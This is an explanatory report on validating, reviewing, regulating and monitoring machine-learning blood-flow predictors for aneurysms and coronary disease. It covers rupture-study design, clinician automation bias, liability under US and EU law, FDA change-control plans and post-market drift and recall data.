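A tool might do more good by identifying patients who can wait for surgery. Oliver-Williams and colleagues suggest that personalised scores could delay surgery for men whose aneurysms have reached 5.5 cm but carry a low risk. The main danger is a rupture in a patient the tool clears to wait, so the maker would have to show a very low rupture rate among these patients.

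### What repeated scans add

Monitoring could reveal change that a single scan can't, but only if the change is larger than the measurement error. When two independent measurements each have a standard deviation s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, so a doctor needs a difference of about 2.8s to be 95 per cent confident that the change is real.

In the error budget for a small brain artery, uncertainty in the outline alone gave a 33 per cent error in shear stress. If the errors on two scans were independent, the computed shear stress would have to change by about 90 per cent between them to be distinguishable from error. In an aorta 2 cm wide, where uncertainty in the outline gave an error of about 12 per cent, a change of a third would be enough. Outlining both scans together with the same software would reduce the change needed, because some errors would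 cancel.

Diameter measurements have the same problem. When an aneurysm appears to have grown by 10 mm or more in a year, ESVS advises doctors to repeat the measurement first. An aneurysm growing at 0.8 mm a year would take more than six years to exceed the 5 mm margin ESVS accepts between repeated measurements.

Rupture also depends on more than flow. An aneurysm ruptures when the stress in its wall exceeds the wall's strength, and *Predictors of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Risks* (Haller, Azarbal and Rugonyi, 2020) states that no scan can measure that strength in a living patient. Samples removed during surgery vary widely in strength. The rupture index therefore uses a statistical estimate. In Singh's study, that estimate came from the patient's sex, the aneurysm's diameter and the thickness of the clot lining it. Two patients with the same sex, diameter and clot thickness would get the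 same estimated strength, even if one patient's wall were half as strong as the other's.

The FDA would treat an alarm that continuously monitored blood pressure as time-critical software. Such an alarm would have the same limitation, because it could detect a surge in pressure but not a wall that had weakened since the last scan.

### What an adequate study would look like

A convincing study would follow people with unruptured aneurysms and count later ruptures. Statisticians often ask for at least 100 events when testing a prediction model. If 1 per cent of aneurysms ruptured each year, observing 100 ruptures would require about 10,000 patient-years, such as 2,000 people followed for five years with no dropouts. At the rate in the English aortic screening programme, where most aneurysms were small, it would require about 160,000 patient-years.

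The British ROAR cohort has already overcome part of this difficulty. Hall and colleagues report that it has recruited 20,445 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms from every neurovascular centre in Britain. The study tracks ruptures through national records of hospital admissions and deaths, so patients who move house or stop answering letters aren't lost to follow-up. At the pooled rate of 0.81 per cent a year, about 165 of them would have a rupture in one year if none were treated. A sub-study, ROAR-FLOW, is examining aneurysm shape and blood flow on the patients' first scans.

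Processing 20,445 scans is a good use for a learned predictor. At ten minutes a case, one computer could finish in about 20 weeks, while a conventional solver on one machine, at three to four hours a case, would need seven to nine years. People would still have to check the outlines, and the scans would have to be good enough to use.

As with a planning tool, the developers should freeze the model in advance, run it only on scans taken before any rupture, and keep its results from the treating doctors. If doctors saw the results and repaired the flagged aneurysms, correct warnings would look like false alarms because those aneurysms never ruptured. The study should follow patients until the day of any treatment and record why each treated patient had it. Hall and colleagues estimate that rupture rates remain reasonably representative if no more than about a quarter of patients are treated.

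The analysis has to cover calibration as well as discrimination. Discrimination, measured by the AUC, is how well a tool ranks riskier aneurysms above safer ones. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rupture rates. If a tool gives each of 500 patients an annual risk of 4 per cent, about 20 should have a rupture within a year. If only 5 do, the tool may still rank patients correctly, but it has overstated their risk fourfold and could lead many of them to have needless surgery. In the review by Arend and colleagues, no study of a classifier that produced probabilities had assessed calibration.

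The team must then compare the existing score with and without predicted flow in the same patients. *Gadolinium-enhanced intracranial aneurysm wall imaging and risk of aneurysm growth and rupture*, a multicentre study, found that aneurysms whose walls lit up on MRI after an injection of contrast dye were more likely to grow or rupture. The link was not independent of size, because larger aneurysms lit up more often. An earlier study of 65 aneurysms had found growth or rupture in 4 of the 19 that lit up and none of the 46 that didn't, but it hadn't adjusted for size. Low shear stress could likewise be linked to rupture without predicting it independently of size.

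The protocol should state what doctors will do at each level of predicted risk. A trial that randomises patients between repair and observation would best show whether acting on the prediction helps, but the last attempt in brain aneurysms recruited 80 of a planned 2,000 patients. Randomising the interval between scans would be easier. Half the patients could have their next scan at the usual time, and the other half at a time that depends on their predicted risk. A wrong prediction would lead to an extra or delayed scan instead of an unnecessary operation.

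### Growth as a substitute outcome

Researchers could get an answer sooner by predicting growth instead of rupture. Growing aneurysms are more likely to rupture, and growth appears on routine scans. Arend and colleagues describe a shape-based model for 44 aneurysms that identified 96 per cent of the growing aneurysms and correctly classed 63 per cent of the others as not growing. Its overall accuracy was 82 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the best single measure of shape. The sample is small, but the design has one important strength, which is that the scan came before the outcome.

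Growth is still an imperfect substitute for rupture. Some aneurysms rupture without anyone seeing them grow, and many grow without rupturing. Doctors often treat an aneurysm once it grows, so nobody finds out whether it would have ruptured. Scan errors can also look like growth. If 100 of 1,000 aneurysms truly grow and the scans wrongly show growth in 5 per cent of the other 900, then 45 of the 145 apparent cases, or 31 per cent, are mistakes. A stricter definition of growth reduces these mistakes but leaves fewer cases to study. In a Japanese cohort that defined growth as at least 2 mm, only 10 of 374 patients with small brain aneurysms were treated for growth over three and a half years.

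Shear stress tends to fall as an aneurysm widens, so a study that computes flow from the later scan will tend to find low shear stress in aneurysms that have grown, whether or not low shear stress caused the growth. Only flow computed from the first scan can count as a prediction. If it predicted growth better than size and shape do, doctors would have a reason to scan some patients sooner. To justify an operation, the simulator's maker would still need to show that the same predictions identify which aneurysms rupture.

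## Who checks a prediction before it affects a patient, and who is responsible?

Even a well-tested predictor will be wrong for some patients, and makers rely on people to notice. The only entry under "Safety" in the FDA summary of HeartFlow's 2025 clearance is that a clinician reviews the analysis before using it as a supplementary aid. The protection this review gives depends on what the clinician can see.

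### What a clinician can check

HeartFlow's software shows the CT images so that the doctor can check the artery model drawn from them. A display like this reveals large mistakes, such as a missing branch or an outline that extends into a neighbouring vein. Smaller mistakes aren't visible, but an outline error of less than half a voxel in a small brain artery can change the calculated shear stress by about a third.

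A doctor can check the blood flow the software assumes if the software displays it and the hospital has measured the patient's flow by MRI or ultrasound. Without a measurement, the doctor can only judge whether the assumed flow is plausible, and a plausible value can still be wrong enough to hide a pressure loss that needs repair. The software's warnings are easy to read, but they cover only the problems its checks can detect.

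A predicted flow field is almost impossible to check by eye. A radiologist who doubts a tumour marked by software can look at the scan again, but an ordinary CT scan doesn't show shear stress. Clinicians can roughly check a predicted pressure loss with a formula that uses blood speed measured by ultrasound, but they have no similar check for shear stress.

### Trained analysts or the treating doctor

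HeartFlow, Keya and FEops employ trained analysts who work on each case before the doctor sees a result. The software's output can instead go straight to the treating doctor, who is then the only reviewer.

Evidence from the coronary arteries supports having a trained reviewer check predictions. *Diagnostic performance of a coronary CT angiography-based deep learning model* reports that a learned CT-derived FFR tool agreed with invasive pressure measurements in 83 per cent of vessels when radiologists supervised it. Accuracy dropped significantly without supervision, mainly because of extra false positives. Supervisors with different levels of experience largely agreed with one another, which suggests that supervision doesn't require rare expertise.

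Even if a network makes a prediction in a second, people still need time to check it. The FDA's summary gives no review times for HeartFlow's analysts. As an illustration, if a careful review takes 20 minutes and a doctor's quick look takes three, a clinic with 24 patients a day needs eight hours for careful reviews, which is a full-time job, and 72 minutes for quick looks. HeartFlow is automating some of its internal quality checks, which may reduce the analysts' work.

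How practical review is also depends on the use. For an aneurysm clinic, a review by the next day is usually soon enough. When a surgeon is comparing six stents, an analyst can approve the original outline once, but nobody will have reviewed the six reshaped vessels unless the surgeon does. In continuous monitoring, nobody could review every estimate, but an analyst could check the outline after each scan.

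### How often do doctors follow wrong advice?

The closest experiment to this subject concerns software that finds brain aneurysms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. The software made a false finding on ten of the scans. The radiologists first saw five examples in which the software was right, and they looked at its marks before the plain images. The table shows how they judged the ten false findings, with three radiologists in each group.

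| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", alone | Same, with software | Follow-up MRIs advised, alone | Same, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

The software helped the residents most, and only their changes were statistically significant. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Readers at every level worked faster with it.

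*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected readers from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Real products should be wrong less often, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be, not how often it will occur in a clinic.

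Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists 200 heart ultrasound studies, half of them showing a severely narrowed aortic valve. The software flagged all 100 severe cases, along with 18 of the 50 moderate ones. The cardiologists often rejected its advice, so the share of severe cases they identified rose only from 79.4 to 83.8 per cent with its help, a difference that could be due to chance. They finished 24 per cent faster with the software. The team developed the software, and its members' affiliations include the company Echo IQ.

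A doctor may also read an image correctly and then follow the software anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents judged breast images alongside risk estimates, some of them wrong. When residents categorised an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4 per cent of the time. Similarly, a surgeon could see that a narrowing looks mild but operate because the predicted pressure loss is 12 mmHg.

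### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the software's competence. Useful explanations and signals of certainty helped, among other things. But three of the 11 also found over-reliance, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested a yes-or-no answer from software shown with a heatmap, which colours the part of an X-ray that influenced the software. Readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the software was wrong. A coloured map of shear stress raises a similar concern because it looks like evidence for a prediction, but the same network produced it.

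Withholding doubtful predictions has side effects too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. The clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without software and 50 per cent when the software showed them a wrong prediction. Replacing the wrong prediction with a message that the model deferred to the clinician recovered part of the loss. However, clinicians who saw this message left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without software. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. When a flow predictor rejects a scan, its message should therefore state that the patient's risk is unknown and name the next test.

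### Is human review a weak safeguard?

None of these experiments used a predicted flow field, and there is reason to expect people to do worse with one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research showing that automation bias grows as advice becomes harder to verify. It also describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. An analyst's approval may therefore make the treating doctor less watchful.

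Review might miss most serious errors. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 50 of 1,000 predictions are seriously wrong, and that 20 of those errors come from outlines that look wrong. A reviewer who notices 70 per cent of those 20 would catch 14 errors and miss 36. If the reviewer also distrusts 2 per cent of the 950 sound predictions, there would be 19 false alarms. These are acceptable if they lead to a catheter measurement, but harmful if the doctor substitutes a guess.

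*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. Of these, 477 were correct where the pathologist had been wrong without help. The software was wrong 120 times, and the pathologist's answer matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those cases. In only 12 of the 93 had the pathologist been right without help. On these figures, AI help did far more good than harm.

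The same figures also support the sceptics. In 81 of the 120 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the software, so there were at most 39 cases in which the pathologist was right and the software was wrong. In at least 31 per cent of those cases (12 of 39), the pathologist deferred to the software. Little harm followed because the software was wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time. Human review can improve on the results of an accurate tool, as the supervised FFR study also found, but it can't make up for missing evidence of accuracy. It is probably most useful when a trained person checks the outline and the treating doctor can compare the result with an independent measurement.

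### What a usability study should test

The FDA's rule for coronary simulators requires human factors tests, and these tests suit any flow predictor. The test users should include junior doctors, since the aneurysm experiment would have looked reassuring if only neuroradiologists had taken part.

The maker can test whether users notice a wrong outline by mixing a few faulty cases into a normal day's work without saying which they are. The faults should range from a missing branch to a barely visible narrowing. As with small sets of test patients, a perfect result from a few doctors is weak evidence. If 15 doctors all notice a fault, up to 18 per cent of doctors might still miss it.

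Testing whether doctors understand an error band requires asking them to make a decision with it rather than quizzing them. Suppose the screen shows the earlier result, a pressure loss of 14 mmHg with a band from 8 to 20, which includes the 10 mmHg threshold. The sensible next step is to measure the pressure with a catheter. A doctor who goes straight to repair has ignored the band. The maker could compare this display with a plain message that the result is too close to the threshold to use.

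The third test is whether doctors can override the tool under time pressure. In a simulated procedure, the software could report a small pressure loss while the catheter shows a large one and the team waits for an answer. The study should record whether the doctor relies on the catheter reading, how long it takes to reject the prediction, and whether the software requires a written reason. The study also needs a control group without the software, because some doctors would wrongly dismiss the catheter reading even without it.

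### Who answers for harm?

Suppose a predictor underestimates the pressure loss across a patient's narrowed aorta, the cardiologist decides against repair, and the patient has a stroke that repair would have prevented.

In the United States, the patient would mostly rely on state law. The cardiologist is liable if their care fell below that of a reasonably careful colleague, and following the software is not in itself a defence. Under HeartFlow's indications, doctors should use the result with the patient's history, other tests and their own judgement, and wording like this makes it harder for a doctor to blame the tool. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and can also be at fault itself, for example for letting untrained staff use the software.

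To win against the maker, the patient generally has to show that the design or the warnings were defective and that this caused the stroke. In most states the maker of a prescription device has to warn only the doctor, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" at all. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks most state claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) it had allowed such claims over a device with 510(k) clearance. A rupture predictor that went through premarket approval could therefore leave patients with less recourse against its maker than a coronary tool with 510(k) clearance.

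The EU's new rules favour the patient more. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The patient must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Several provisions matter for a learned predictor:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses.
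- It also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction". A plausible but wrong pressure is hardly obvious, so this will seldom help.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely. The maker can rebut the presumption.
- The maker's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else, such as the cardiologist, also made a mistake.

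That last rule means that insisting on a doctor's review of every result protects a maker much less from liability. The maker may still try to recover part of the compensation from the doctor or hospital under national law. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, though Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland excludes this defence.

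The directive doesn't make doctors liable, so national negligence law still applies to them. A hospital that builds its own predictor counts as a manufacturer, but it can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product into service, which the directive defines as first use "in the course of a commercial activity". It is unclear whether a public hospital's care of its patients fits that phrase. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased predictor outside the maker's control, perhaps by retraining it on local patients, also takes on the maker's liability once it puts the modified product into service.

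EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's new act takes effect on the day of the deadline. According to Pinsent Masons, it makes AI decision-support tools in medicine subject to strict liability and abolishes the old cap on damages. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

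Fear of liability can distort how clinicians check predictions. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for medicolegal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

### What a hospital should settle first

The main American guidance for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI released on 17 September 2025 (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the coalition brings together health care organisations and technology companies.

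It recommends a formal governance structure that covers both purchased tools and those built in-house, a named person with technical expertise to lead it, and regular reports to the hospital's board. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and examined it for bias, and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that represents local patients. The hospital and vendor should agree during contract discussions on who monitors the tool. When appropriate, hospitals should tell patients that AI directly affects their care. They should also report safety events confidentially to an independent body.

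The guidance is high-level by its own description, so a committee considering a flow predictor would have to add its own questions, such as which flow rate the software uses when the patient has had no MRI and who checks the outline at night. The obvious local test for a planning tool is to run it on past patients whose catheter measurements the hospital already holds, before any doctor sees a live prediction.

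In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The certification does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could still buy an inaccurate flow predictor if its committee never asked for catheter data.

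## What must be monitored and controlled once the software is in use?

When a hospital tests a flow predictor on its own past patients, the results can go out of date even if nobody changes the network. HeartFlow freezes its algorithms before each release, but the scans, the patients and the people preparing the input can all change afterwards.

### How a frozen network gets worse

The scanner is probably the most common cause. A new CT machine, or a new version of the software that reconstructs images from its raw data, can make vessel edges look sharper or softer. That shifts the vessel outline, and even a small shift can noticeably change the predicted pressure loss. A maker can reduce this risk by testing on a realistic mix of machines. HeartFlow tested a plaque-measuring algorithm on 100 patients for its July 2025 clearance, and the FDA's summary shows that the mix of scanner brands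 closely matched that of its customers. The test set included no Fujifilm or Hitachi machines, which produced under 1 per cent of HeartFlow's cases, so the test would not cover a hospital that switched to one of them.

The mix of patients also changes, and this affects how often the software's positive results are correct. In the NXT trial, HeartFlow's software flagged 106 patients, of whom 69 (65 per cent) had restricted flow. Suppose doctors began using it on a healthier group in which 10 per cent had restricted flow. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 278 of every 1,000 patients, of whom only 86 (31 per cent) would have restricted flow.

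A product's intended population can also broaden. The FDA first authorised HeartFlow's simulator for stable patients with symptoms, but the 2025 indications cover adults with suspected coronary disease. HeartFlow's intended-use page keeps the narrower wording for sites that use only the FFR analysis. HeartFlow's annual report for 2025 lists predicting risk in people without symptoms as a development goal. Doctors may use the software outside its label before the company expands that label.

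Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish a change in the inputs from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. Concept drift can affect blood-flow simulators even though the laws of physics stay the same, because a network that receives only an artery's shape has learned how much blood such arteries usually carry. In patients with diseased small vessels in the heart muscle, maximal flow is lower, so the same narrowing causes a smaller fall in pressure. The network would overestimate that fall, while one that also received the patient's measured flow might not.

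Analysts are another source of change. According to an older assessment of HeartFlow for NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments and technology, an analyst can edit any part of the analysis, and the edits can affect the estimated FFR. New analysts, or new instructions to existing ones, could therefore change the results even if the software stays the same.

### Signals that don't require the true flow

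The true flow is rarely measured, so most monitoring must be indirect. The simplest signal is the share of scans the software rejects. If a hospital sends 200 scans a month and the usual rejection rate is 8.4 per cent, it should expect about 17 rejections, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 9 and 25. Thirty in one month would be a good reason to investigate. A hospital with 20 scans a month expects one or two rejections, so it could not tell a doubled rate from chance. The maker sees cases from every hospital, so it is better placed to notice such a change.

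A stable rejection rate is weak reassurance, because the software may accept altered images. The maker should also track the inputs, such as the average vessel width, the assumed flow rate and how far each shape is from the training data. If vessel widths have a standard deviation of 15 per cent across patients, a monthly average of 200 patients varies by only about 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent shift after a scanner upgrade would stand out.

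The shift could still have a harmless cause, such as a new clinic that refers more women. If the hospital has kept the raw scanner data, it can check by reconstructing the same scans with the old and new software and running the predictor on both. Any difference in the predictions then comes from the reconstruction, because the patients are the same.

A third method is to rerun a random sample of cases on the reference solver. If this hospital sampled one case in 20, it would rerun ten a month, which would take about 40 hours of computing at four hours each. One month's sample is too small to show much on its own. If the rate of serious disagreement rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one in that sample would rise from 40 to 80 per cent, so a single one could easily occur at either rate. Over six months, the hospital would expect nine serious disagreements instead of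 three, a clearer difference. Checking extra cases chosen for their unusual shapes would reveal problems faster, but the hospital should count them separately.

Reruns can't reveal errors that the network shares with the solver. Finding those requires measurements in patients.

### Comparing predictions with later measurements

Some patients go on to have a catheter or pressure-wire examination, and the hospital can compare the result with the prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.08 for individual errors in FFR, the average error over 50 such patients has a standard error of about 0.01, so a new bias of 0.03 should be detectable. Detecting it matters because even a small constant bias changes which patients are treated.

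Doctors mostly reserve wire measurements for patients the software has flagged, so a rise in missed cases is hard to detect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have restricted flow and the software finds 86 per cent of them, with false alarms in 21 per cent of the others. If its sensitivity fell to 70 per cent, the number of missed patients would rise from 42 to 90. But the share of flagged patients whose disease the wire confirms would fall only from 64 to 59 per cent, so the hospital would have almost no sign that it was sending more sick people home.

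Finding patients whom the software wrongly cleared would require measuring some of those it cleared, which is hard to justify when the procedure carries risk. An alternative is to link predictions to hospital records and look for cleared patients who return with a heart attack or need a stent. This is slower, and some of the returns will have other causes.

A planning tool is easier to monitor than a rupture predictor if the team measures the pressure loss after every repair. A rupture predictor can be checked directly only against the rate of rupture. At one rupture per 100 patients a year, a hospital following 200 patients would see about two a year, far too few to show that the tool had deteriorated.

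### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

When monitoring shows a problem, the maker will usually want to retrain the network. A 510(k) device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The maker first decides whether a change needs one. According to HeartFlow's annual report, when the company decides it doesn't, it records its reasons in a "letter to file". The FDA can later disagree, and can require the company to stop selling the modified product or recall it. Canada is stricter about small changes, and HeartFlow amends its licence there for every minor software release.

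A predetermined change control plan offers more certainty. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan with the product. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. Such plans are still unusual. Innolitics counted eight among 92 clearances of AI devices for cardiology in 2025, and HeartFlow's was the only one for a product that estimates FFR.

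HeartFlow's plan permits three changes:

- adjusting the training settings to suit new training data
- adding three-dimensional spatial context as an input
- fine-tuning the processing of the network's output in certain complex regions

All three concern the detection of plaque, the deposits in the artery wall, and not the calculation of flow or FFR. Each new version must be no worse than the original in its sensitivity for plaque and its error in plaque volume, within set limits that the public summary doesn't give.

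The new version's Dice score must also stay above 0.7. This score measures the overlap between the software's marking and an expert's, and equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If each marks 100 points and they share 80, the score is 0.8, the same as the cleared version's. An update could meet this requirement by sharing only slightly more than 70, so the limits on sensitivity and volume probably matter more.

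Comparing each version with the original is sound. If a maker compared each update only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test. HeartFlow must also describe each released change in the product's labelling, where a hospital would learn about it.

The same approach could work for a learned flow predictor. The FDA would decide case by case, but a plan for the aortic predictor might divide the likely changes like this:

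| Change | Likely treatment | Reason or test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same network on more patients of the kind already on the label | In the plan | No worse than the original against catheter measurements, overall and in each patient group |
| Add simulated vessels from the same reference solver | In the plan | Same test, plus the worst cases against the solver |
| Accept a named new scanner or reconstruction method | In the plan | Same patients processed both ways, then a sample with catheter measurements |
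| Reject more scans | In the plan | Publish the new rejection rate |
| Reject fewer scans | Probably a new submission | Admits patients whom the cleared version refused |
| Change how the solver sets its boundary conditions | Probably a new submission | Could shift every prediction |
| Let the treating doctor replace the trained analyst | New submission | Removes a check on the outline |
| Add children, another vessel or a claim about rupture | New submission | Changes the intended use |

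The tests should cover individual patients as well as averages. If an update leaves the average unchanged but shifts individual FFR readings with a standard deviation of 0.03, a patient whose reading was 0.79 has about a 37 per cent chance of a new reading above 0.80. When doctors follow an aneurysm for years, the effect of an update between two scans could be mistaken for a change in the patient. The hospital should therefore rerun the old scan on the new version before comparing the two results.

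### The maker's continuing duties

A plan covers only the changes it lists. The maker's other duties, including running a quality system, apply throughout the product's life. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation replaced the older American rule on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016. Under the older rule, which still applied when the FDA cleared HeartFlow's 2025 version, a maker had to review, approve and document design changes even when they needed no submission to the FDA. HeartFlow's notified body audits the company once a year under a scheme that covers several countries, and the FDA can inspect it with or without notice.

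A maker must investigate complaints, and it must report to the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely do so if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties. A maker that corrects or withdraws a product to reduce a risk to health must report that too, and the FDA can order a recall if serious harm is reasonably probable.

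Cybersecurity must also be monitored, because many of these products run on the maker's servers and receive scans over the internet. HeartFlow tests its software for vulnerabilities and fixes bugs almost monthly. Security patches can also cause errors in a neural network, since an updated software library can slightly change the network's arithmetic. A sensible precaution is to rerun a fixed set of scans after every patch and compare the results with the stored ones.

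### What has gone wrong so far

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events for reports on AI devices that the agency had cleared from 2010 to 2023. Of the 943 they found, 101 concerned the product code for coronary simulation from CT scans, the third-highest count of any code. Ninety-four described malfunctions, seven described injuries and none described a death. Nearly all 101 probably concern HeartFlow, because RegDataLab's *PJA — Coronary Vascular Physiologic Simulation Software Class II* lists only one other company's product under that code, Keya's. It is unclear whether 101 is many for the amount of use, because the database doesn't record how often doctors used the software.

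One of the injuries dates from January 2019. A patient with a negative HeartFlow result later developed serious chest pain and went for an urgent catheter examination after a CT scan showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst. Babic and colleagues think "injury" is the wrong category because the software itself had not failed, but that is debatable. User error can make an event reportable, and HeartFlow's analysts help to produce every result, so the patient still received a false negative from the product. The case also shows that such errors come to light when a patient who was sent home gets worse.

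HeartFlow does not appear to have recalled its simulator. An April 2026 copy of the FDA's *TPLC* record for software that simulates coronary flow from X-ray images lists six clearances and no adverse events or recalls.

Software that handles *measured* FFR has a longer record of faults, including the following two, neither of which involved a neural network. Merge Healthcare recalled a program at up to 24 sites in 2016 because it could display a wrong FFR value during recording, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1778-2017*. RegDataLab's *Z-0885-2022 Class II Ongoing* describes a 2022 recall of 3,216 Volcano systems that could match pressure readings to the artery incorrectly if a doctor measured FFR before a certain other step in the same session.

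The largest case began in November 2018. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Volcano V2.5 FFR/IFR software* (2019) covers 3,667 units that could malfunction when connected to certain other monitoring systems. The company told hospitals to call for help if the aortic pressure reading was misaligned by more than 3 mmHg. If the pressure is 90 mmHg in the aorta and 72 mmHg beyond a narrowing, the FFR is 0.80, but an aortic reading 3 mmHg too high lowers the result to 0.77. The FDA posted the recall 13 months after it began and closed it in July 2022. A hospital that used those systems to check a flow predictor could have mistaken an error in the wire measurement for an error in the predictor.

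### Do reports and recalls catch AI errors?

Public records probably miss many software faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, so the first year deserves the closest monitoring. The study leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. This omission matters for a flow predictor that runs on the maker's own server, because the maker can replace a faulty version overnight without retrieving anything from hospitals.

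Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 devices to the FDA's adverse-event database and to safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, looking for warnings that came before or alongside recalls. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 had no entry in either source, so neither would have given any sign of trouble with them.

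In the same study, the recall rate was 2.6 per cent for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 per cent for those without one. Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without reported validation. These are associations, and may arise because weaker manufacturers both skip studies and make more mistakes. Stand-alone software had a recall rate of 2.1 per cent, against 12.1 per cent for software combined with hardware. Stand-alone software may be safer, or its errors may be harder to see and easier to correct without public notice.

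The reports are often incomplete. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices in general.

Better forms would not solve the deeper problem, which is that the system collects reports of individual failures, while a drifting network's errors are visible only across many patients. If a predictor starts to read 0.03 too low for everyone, a patient whose wire value is 0.81 gets a report of 0.78. No doctor would call that a malfunction, since errors of that size are normal. Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in the training data or in the conditions of use, and check performance in each patient group. Makers would find this burdensome, and they can report only the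 changes they know about, which might not include a hospital's new reconstruction software.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges the gap, noting that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices behave in changing conditions. The agency asked which measures companies and hospitals already use, what triggers a closer look, how they balance expert review with automatic monitoring, and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The document is explicitly not guidance and proposes no new policy, and the FDA does not appear to have published a follow-up in the year since.
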